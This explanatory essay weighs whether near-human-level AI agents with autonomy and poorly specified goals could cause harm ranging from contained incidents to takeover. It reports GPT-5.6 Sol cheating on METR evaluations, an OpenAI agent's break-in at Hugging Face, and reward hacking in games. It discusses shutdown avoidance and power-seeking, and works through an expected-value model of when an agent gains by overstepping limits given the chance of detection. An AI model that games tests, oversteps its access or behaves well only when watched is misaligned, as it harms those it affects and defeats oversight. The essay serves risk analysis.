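# Can near-human-level AI be dangerous? Autonomy, poorly specified goals, and the limits set by physics and computing

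## What the question means, and where AI systems stand against human ability

A near-human-level AI system is about as able as a skilled person at most work that people do through a computer, though better at some tasks and worse at others. Most warnings about AI concern superintelligence, meaning a system far more able than the best people, or than large organisations of people, in nearly every field. A more modest claim is that a system of roughly human ability could do serious harm if it is free to act and has a goal that its author stated badly. If that claim is right, the danger comes before superintelligence and doesn't depend on superintelligence ever being built. If it is wrong, there will be some time in which capable machines make mistakes that everyone can survive and learn from.

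### Ability, autonomy and goals

"Human-level" is a loose term. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an essay on an online forum, points out that human-level AI "is not one thing", since an advanced system will probably be far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others. People also vary enormously in ability. The benchmark here is a competent professional at a desk, rather than a genius or a company. Superintelligence is far beyond that level. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

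An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a chatbot answers one question at a time. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

Autonomy is how much an agent may do, for how long and with what access, before a person checks it. It differs from physical agency, which is the power to move things in the world. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) illustrates the difference with three examples: a thermostat has a little physical agency and no autonomy, a program that predicts reoffending for a judge has no physical agency, and a driverless car has some of both. An agent that works through a computer can have a great deal of autonomy without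 any physical agency.

A poorly specified goal is an instruction, score or reward that differs from what its author wanted. Suppose a company tells its support desk to close every complaint within a day and pays a bonus for doing so. Some staff start closing complaints without answering them, so the figures reach 100 per cent while customers are still waiting. An AI agent given the same instruction may do the same without malice, because the instruction was only to close complaints. Researchers use the term specification gaming for meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. Schneier finds the same pattern in tax avoidance, where people obey the tax code but subvert its intent. A task that nobody could complete as set is also a poorly specified goal, because an agent that keeps trying can succeed only by illegitimate means. Access, money and staying switched on are useful for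 achieving many different goals, and theorists call them instrumental goals.

### Four sizes of harm

Arguments about dangerous AI tend to mix outcomes of very different severity. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months there would be either a disaster with very large numbers of deaths or the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and adds that even among people who worry about these risks, few expect an overthrow so soon. Either event could happen without the other, and there are also less severe harms to consider.

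A contained incident hurts one organisation or a few, and people notice it, stop it and repair most of the damage. One example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which OpenAI traced to its own agents in July 2026. In a costly disruption, payments, hospital systems or electricity fail across a region or an industry for days or weeks before they are restored. Losses may run to billions, and some people may die because help came late. A catastrophe with mass deaths kills thousands of people or many more. In a takeover, AI systems gain power that people cannot take back, even by acting together.

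Mass deaths and AI takeover can each happen without the other. If a system helped to start a pandemic and its owners switched it off the same week, that would be a catastrophe but not a takeover. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* defines takeover as any state of the world in which an AI has sole control over the future, and treats the killing of all humans as just one example. Destruction only requires breaking things, while a lasting takeover also requires keeping things running afterwards. So even a long record of contained incidents shows that agents do harm, but not that they could do harm of every size.

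### One model, many copies

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by adjusting these numbers until its outputs score well, usually over weeks or months on thousands of chips. The finished file can then be copied and run on many suitable computers at once. Each additional running copy needs more chips and electricity but no further training, whereas every new skilled person has to be raised and educated from the start.

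Engineers measure computation in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and FLOP per joule measures its energy efficiency. Training a model takes a very large number of FLOPs once, and each copy then uses far fewer for each word it produces. Better software lets the same hardware do more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the FLOPs needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance have fallen about threefold a year, which has the same effect as tripling the number of chips each year. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for these software improvements.

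Some recent progress, however, limits how many copies of a system can run at once. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large gains in mathematics, science and software to letting models use more computing power before they answer. A chip that spends longer on one answer has less time for other copies, so a system's owner can run the fewest copies of its most able version.

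### How close the systems of late 2026 come

The newest models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the use of AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the breadth of human ability) or "jagged AGI", according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Researchers have settled on the word "jagged" for this uneven ability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described systems that answered expert questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long tasks.

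The best-known attempt to measure the gap between AI and human ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. A curve fitted to the agent's successes and failures gives the estimated chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes, and it may still fail at shorter ones.

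*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By spring 2026, models had reached the upper end of what METR said it could measure without new tasks. It estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. METR's January 2026 suite held 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more and only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With so few long tasks, choices in the analysis matter more. METR reported in March 2026 that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

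The measure then failed in a different way for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because specification gaming distorted the results. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR counted as cheating any run in which the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had evaluated on the same basic setup. Sol's horizon is about 11 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, about 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR regarded none of these figures as robust.

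Outsiders have since checked the statistics. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for them hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in a forum post titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between the people timed would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the level of ability at any given date,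 and comparing AI systems with people depends on that level.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges a further problem: the original tasks all came from software engineering or research, and AI ability varies greatly between kinds of work. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this with a new suite that has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because reinforcement learning,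 which rewards a model for success, works well where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, but is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to show.

Figures from real workplaces are lower than the benchmark's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the job. It is 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a stricter threshold of 80 per cent success and estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes of human work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, some 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's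 chart imply. Naam is arguing a case, and the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment. Part of the gap also comes from whose work was timed, because METR used generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the system may need only a tenth of the time. Still, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reached a similar verdict at Epoch AI, a research institute. She tried six models on the institute's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

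On this evidence, the systems of late 2026 fall somewhat short of near-human-level as defined above, though they may reach it soon. They match or beat skilled people at much well-specified technical work but are not yet dependable at the judgement that surrounds it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up AI research at that company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with human researchers still in control of the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the faster rise is due to AI.

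### Two opposed answers

Some of the strongest warnings of November 2026 depend on superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mother Jones also quotes, expects AI systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization" if AI first advances AI research in a feedback loop that produces much stronger systems. Opinion is divided on how dangerous AI would be without that step.

One answer is that a near-human-level system with wide autonomy and a poorly specified goal could cause mass deaths or even take over, because it can do what a dangerous person can do and can also copy itself. Another is that such a system would meet the obstacles that have always stopped ambitious people and would also need people to keep it running, so its harm would be limited to incidents and disruption. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* has elements of both answers. It concludes that human-level AI is "already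 dangerous", but also notes that an AI of that level which killed everyone would not last long unless it had worked out how to keep the power on and fix broken hard drives.

The two sides disagree about whether agents with poorly specified goals do harm or mostly just fail at their tasks. They also differ on how much faster and more efficient thinking can become under the laws of physics, and on how many copies of an AI system the world's existing chips and power stations could run. Another dispute is whether extra computing would bring foresight and better plans, or run into things that no amount of calculation can predict. Finally, they disagree about how badly agents could damage digital infrastructure before people restored it, and how long a system that can't do physical work could manage without people to do it.

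## The case that near-human-level systems can be dangerous

The case for danger rests on four premises. First, it is hard to state a goal exactly. Second, agents with very different goals can use the same few means to reach them, such as money, access and computing power. Third, a capable agent will find those means. Fourth, if such an agent has enough autonomy, it can use them before a person checks what it is doing. None of this requires superintelligence, malice or consciousness. Many critics accept a weak reading of each premise but doubt the strong one.

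Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) broke the argument into steps and gave each a probability. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reviewed the philosophical debate that followed and judged it unsettled.

### Goals that miss their mark

Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes with it, which Carlsmith calls a proxy. In one case, designers wanted an agent to win a boat race in a video game and rewarded it for points. The agent learned to steer in circles and kept collecting the same points. In another, people rated a system on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to position its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

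Bales and colleagues call this reward misspecification. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. For example, researchers trained an agent to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. Shields helped against the monsters, so the agent learned to collect shields, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. A better score would have fixed the boat's behaviour but not the shield collector's, because the shield collector was already scored correctly.

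Both mistakes are easy to fix in a game. Carlsmith expects such mistakes to become harder to fix as agents improve, because able agents find solutions that people would not have thought of. That ability makes them worth having, but it also means that people can't foresee how an agent will hit its target while missing the purpose behind it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that examples from simple systems prove little about modern ones. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that a system that has learned from nearly every area of human knowledge won't take instructions that literally.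 He adds that misalignment (the gap between a system's goals and the goals people want it to have) comes in degrees. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

Thorstad is right about degrees, a point that strong readings of the argument often neglect. His exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because he only asked a chatbot what it would do, and its answer had no consequences. Carlsmith had already distinguished understanding what people want from pursuing it, and expected more capable systems to have that understanding anyway. The cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol fits this distinction fairly well, although cheating on a software test is far less harmful than giving people tumours.

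The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, published in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence would not correct bad goals by itself. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reply that a system with truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and seek ethical coherence, so it might not keep its original goal. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. Their answer is especially strong for near-human-level systems, because humans are the only known example of that level of ability and some of them have had terrible goals.

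### The same means for different goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bales and colleagues point out that money would help an AI system whose sole aim is to prove mathematical theorems, because it could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Money would help just as much with curing a disease or winning an election. Carlsmith takes a list of such instrumental goals from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which follows work by Stephen Omohundro from 2008. The list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Carlsmith defines "power" as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, so power is useful almost by definition.

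He gives the example of a faulty system that runs an electricity grid and does not seek power. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its goal makes it supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly until engineers notice and fix the fault. If the system also broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted the engineers, it could do more harm than its original powers allowed.

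Rudimentary AI systems have already learned to control resources to earn reward. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers saw the hiders, yet the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith cites the experiment but cautions that it is unclear how much these agents planned, and that the researchers were not trying to discourage such behaviour.

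Thorstad's main objection is that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it. Agents have several goals at once and won't always sacrifice the others for one. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Even an agent that does pursue power may want only a little, and a takeover requires agents that seek enough to disempower humanity permanently.

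Carlsmith had considered a similar objection, that most people don't seem especially hungry for power. He thinks this depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is compatible with the bank example, because picking up the cheque takes little effort and hurts nobody, while the bank's money belongs to someone else. So the question for an AI system is how much weight it gives to other people when power is easy to get but taking it would hurt them.

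Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. Their model, which Thorstad explains in order to criticise it, has an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. E is an average over the different rewards that the agent might have. A state has a lot of power, in other words, if an agent in it could do well whichever of many goals it turned out to have.

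In another case, the agent chooses between a room with several connected places and a shutdown state that it can never leave. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements will lead the agent to choose the room as to choose shutdown, because the room has more places where a high reward might land. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

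Thorstad disputes the inference, not the theorem. A real agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them, so one that values shutdown most will shut down. He also alters the example by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it never returns. By the theorem, more goals now favour Dreamland than the room. If the number of goals favouring an option were a good guide to what an agent will do, engineers could make agents safe by adding harmless states like these. It is easier to believe that the number is a poor guide, in which case the theorem predicts little about any particular system. Developers also don't draw goals at random. As Bales and colleagues report, Ben Goertzel argued in 2015 that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will constrain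 the goals that AI systems develop.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the thesis but suspects that it may have limited use for prediction, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He thinks it is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A single near-human-level system has no such chance, so a general drive for power is a weak reason to fear it. These objections don't defeat the more modest claim that a capable agent has a reason to take an unauthorised action when it would plainly help with its task.

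### When overstepping pays

An agent that maximises expected value can gain by exceeding the limits its owner set. Suppose the permitted means succeed with probability 0.6, and an out-of-scope action raises this to 0.9. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and overstepping carries a penalty F if it is detected, which happens with probability c. Staying in scope is then worth 0.6 on average and overstepping is worth 0.9 − cF, so the agent will overstep unless cF exceeds 0.3. If the penalty is as large as the value of success, detection has to be more than 30 per cent likely to deter the agent. If the penalty is three times as large, detection has to be more than 10 per cent likely.

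Next, suppose that the task is impossible as set, so the allowed means succeed with probability 0. If overstepping has probability q of producing a result that counts as success, it is worth q − cF, and the agent gains by overstepping unless the expected penalty, cF, is larger than q. Without a penalty, a one-in-a-hundred chance of success is enough. If overstepping still works nine times in ten, the expected penalty has to be above 0.9 to deter the agent, three times what was needed before. The owner may not know that the task is impossible, and so may not realize that the usual penalty is now too weak.

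Undoing the result without adding a penalty works badly in such cases. If the owner cancels every success he traces to an overstep, overstepping is worth 0.9 × (1 − c), where c is the chance of detection. On the ordinary task, this falls below 0.6 once c exceeds one third. On the impossible task, it stays above zero until detection is certain, because an agent that was going to fail anyway loses nothing by overstepping.

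People rely on similar incentives with one another. Carlsmith describes a contractor, Bob, who works for his own profit and has no particular loyalty to his client. The client pays him, gives him no access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. These safeguards may fail without anyone noticing if Bob is better at hacking or avoiding detection than the client supposes.

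An agent acts on its own estimate of c, which may be wrong. A less capable agent may misbehave where a more capable one would expect to be caught and hold back. Carlsmith therefore expects weaker systems to misbehave more often in situations where people will catch and correct them, and he calls these cases warning shots. He also expects them to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not anyone has fixed the systems' underlying goals. On this view, near-human-level agents could cause many visible incidents, and a later decline in incidents would be poor evidence of safety.

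Thorstad's scruples about the bank can be added to the same sum. If w is the weight that an agent gives to the rules, or to the people its action would hurt, the agent oversteps only if cF + w is less than 0.3. For most people in front of a bank vault, w is large enough on its own to stop them from stealing. For an AI model, w depends on training, which can go wrong subtly. Carlsmith warns that a developer who penalises lies may teach a system to avoid only the lies that would be detected. That system would behave as though w were large whenever it expected someone to check.

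Autonomy affects several parts of the calculation. An agent that works for a week without review has a lower c than one whose work a person reads every hour, and wide access gives it more out-of-scope actions to choose from. Autonomy also lets people hand over far more tasks than they could supervise, so even a low rate of oversteps can produce many cases. If a model oversteps in one task out of 10,000, a firm that gives it 100 tasks a week will wait about two years, on average, for the first overstep, while a service that runs a million tasks a day will have about 100 every day.

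### Agents without lasting goals

These arguments assume that an agent weighs odds in pursuit of a goal, and some critics doubt that AI systems have goals in the required sense. Bales and colleagues describe an old argument that they will, because a system that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected value is open to manipulation, and sufficiently advanced systems won't be. Thornley and Bales have both replied that the connection is less straightforward. Eric Drexler argues that developers could and should build advanced AI without such goals. But goals are useful for complicated work, so developers may add them deliberately. The makers of Auto-GPT, an early AI assistant, tried to do so by giving ChatGPT access to the internet and other ways to act.

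Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system make and carry out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world, or act enough like this that the description predicts its behaviour. Critics sometimes suppose that it requires more, but the objectives needn't be simple, long-term or constant from one situation to the next. Even a system whose goal lasts a single afternoon has reason to prefer a 0.9 chance of achieving it to a 0.6 chance.

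A takeover is different because it would take sustained effort. Carlsmith notes that short-term goals give a system much less reason to deceive people or hoard resources, since doing so helps only later, though a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. The lack of lasting goals is therefore a good reason to expect smaller harms, but a much weaker reason to expect fewer. This protection will also weaken if tasks get longer. Carlsmith expects people to want systems that can run factories and companies or manage scientific experiments, and such work needs goals that last for months.

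### From overstepping to a loss of control

Carlsmith's six premises extend the argument from misbehaviour to existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. They concern systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems must also make plans and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. A near-human-level system may or may not qualify, because it must beat the best people at something important but can be mediocre at everything else. Carlsmith says neither human-level AI nor superintelligence is necessary, and concedes that his criteria include some systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

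| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
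| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, so the total deserves little trust. The comparison between the rows is more informative. On his numbers, a trillion dollars of damage is about two and a half times as likely as permanent disempowerment, because he gave people a 60 per cent chance of containing the problem even after harm on that scale. For anyone who believes the first two premises have already come true, the remaining four give about 10 per cent.

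The fifth premise is the hardest for near-human-level systems to meet. Carlsmith points out that outperforming the best individual workers does not mean outperforming the best organisations with the best technology. One artificial criminal of roughly human ability would face the same police, banks and armies as a human one. Bales and colleagues list ways in which AI systems might still gain great power. The systems might become far more able than people, or people might hand them power because they are useful, as a military might do with its drones. There might also be a great many of them, which Bales and colleagues call supernumerosity.

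### Numbers in place of superior intelligence

Holden Karnofsky worked out the argument from numbers in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagines an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, and no more. Whoever trained it owns, or has rented, an enormous amount of computing power. Once training ends, the same amount of computing can run copies of the finished system:

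copies for a year = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per copy × 3.15 × 10^7)

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train and run "transformative" AI. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 FLOP and that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds. Dividing that by the roughly 31.5 million seconds in a year gives about 317 million copies, each running for a year.

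Karnofsky calculates that this many copies would be more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He calls this number a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had, until there were billions of them. He suggests imagining a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks most of us would worry about them, even though they had no bodies on Earth.

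The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio between the computing power used to train a system and the computing power used to run it. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 32 million copies. Models that work longer before they answer need more computing power per copy. Karnofsky's inputs were also guesses about the 2030s, so an estimate for the chips and models of 2026 requires a separate calculation.

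Karnofsky assumes that AI systems have a motive rather than inferring it from their capacity for harm. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and then considers whether they would win. He defends this approach by saying that very few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried, and that anyone about to build another should have to explain why it would be safe. That is a fair argument for caution, but it doesn't make the attempt any more likely. Thorstad's objection, that someone still has to show the systems would seek that much power, applies to a million copies as much as to one.

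The other large assumption is that the copies would cooperate. Karnofsky notes that they would have many ways to communicate, down to opening email accounts, but they could communicate without having a common purpose. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a post on an online forum, suggests that digital copies of a person would have identical values and so might be extraordinarily good at coordination. Carlsmith also thinks that copies may be able to coordinate and share information much better than human groups do. However, copies with the same weights can still have different goals. If a thousand copies are each trying to finish a different customer's task, each has a different aim, and some of those customers will be competitors.

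Copies of an AI system can do harm together without cooperating. They have the same weights, so a flaw from training is present in all of them, and the same situation may trigger it everywhere at once. If a million copies handle payments for different companies and all misread the same unusual instruction, the effect could look like a coordinated attack even though the copies had no contact with each other. A shared flaw could cause serious disruption in this way, but a takeover would require the copies to pursue a common plan for a long time while people tried to stop them. Karnofsky compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people move quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to act together. The comparison supports his view that the change could be fast, but it also shows how much has to be in place first, since rebels usually share a grievance and a belief that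 others will join in.

### Whether the danger waits for superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the most pessimistic writers on AI, expect the danger to come from systems far more able than any person. On their book's website, under the question *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they argue that people assume an AI would need a civilisation because humans do. One running copy of an AI isn't necessarily comparable to one person, so counting copies as if they were people may mislead. Karnofsky also accepts that a vastly superior intelligence could defeat humanity, but he thinks the danger would remain even if AI never got much beyond human ability.

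Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless agree with Karnofsky that large numbers would come quickly. They guess that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, which they liken to a small nation, though such fleets "aren't all working in harmony". They expect that once AI systems are clever enough to take over with a million copies, a million copies will soon exist. If they are right that far greater ability is what matters, there may be a period in which near-human-level systems cause incidents and disruption but could not take over. Under Karnofsky's argument, there could be such a period only if something limited the number of copies or kept them from working together.

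Part of this dispute is about what "human-level" means. The forum poster guesses that roughly human-level models could kill everyone if they took over their own servers and ran many fast copies of themselves. A commenter replies that this is no longer human-level AI, because a system equivalent to all of humanity with perfect coordination is "literally a superintelligence". The commenter adds that the first human-level systems might even run fifty times slower than a person. The commenter has a point about the group, which would be far more able than any large organisation. But each copy would still be near-human-level, and a developer who tested one copy at a time would find nothing superhuman about it.

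One commenter under the post argues that an AI with the abilities of an ambitious, intelligent, charismatic and methodical human, and with very unhuman motives, could plausibly kill everyone even without copying or improving itself. The commenter finds no reassurance in history, because hardly any such person has tried to destroy all of humanity. Someone answers that many people have tried to wipe out part of humanity and very few have succeeded, and another commenter replies that some did. The worst of them had governments and armies to carry out their orders. A near-human-level system would need copies of itself, machines or willing people to do the same work, and matching a dictator's abilities would not by itself provide them.

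## The case that any harm would stay limited

Sceptics of AI catastrophe have made their case mostly in newspapers, interviews and blogs. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any academic work that develops it systematically. One popular argument they examine is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as biased algorithms and lost privacy, but the danger could be real even if it does. The arguments that bear on the size of the harm concern what would stop a capable system with a bad goal.

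The fullest of these is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet, which changed most of life but took decades to do it and left people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing, but they deny that great ability by itself leads to great harm.

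### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. More intelligent individuals don't always have more power, either. For example, a brilliant prisoner may have less power than a dull official who approves payments.

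On this view, people lose control of an AI system only after two steps. Its abilities bring it power, and it then uses that power against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give very powerful systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step, which they say engineers have long experience of doing. Designers can limit a program's access to what its task requires and make its actions reversible, and auditors can check its work. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs included circuit breakers that halt trading automatically.

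They also doubt that AI will have much advantage over people who are themselves using AI. Computers easily beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but few important tasks are like that. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

The best reply is that people of ordinary ability have done great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. The teenagers had no office or authority over others, and needed only a computer and a connection to other people's computers to do that kind of harm.

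An agent that breaks into a computer uses its ability to gain power that no one gave it. Limits on access therefore have to withstand the agent's own attempts to get around them, which is harder than deciding what access to give it. Still, the distinction between ability and power is sound, and it makes the danger from near-human-level systems easier to assess. That danger depends less on how clever such a system is than on which accounts, machines and money it has or can get.

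### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

A new AI method has no effect on the world until someone builds a product from it and people change their work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this takes longest where errors have the most serious consequences. They compiled a list of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

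Hospitals learned the value of caution from a tool that the software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results depended partly on doctors having already suspected the condition.

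Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution will stop an AI system that takes instructions too literally, because an agent has to behave sensibly with little responsibility before people give it more. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

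But people have taken up AI quickly. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, whereas only 20 per cent had adopted personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most people used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old and mostly describe chatbots. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs and when AI does half of them. He thinks the gap could be very short.

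A more serious problem concerns who uses a model first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, rather than when developers build it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit that. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, and it was running without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. No customer had adopted it, nobody had come to trust it through smaller jobs, and it harmed an organisation that had never agreed to use it.

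In a 2026 essay written before the break-in, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were thinking of human attackers, but the same is true of an agent that takes out-of-scope actions. Slow adoption keeps hospitals and courts from depending on a bad agent, and it makes people unlikely to hand over an army or a power grid in a hurry, but it offers little protection from an agent that enters an organisation's systems without permission.

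### Defenders with the same tools

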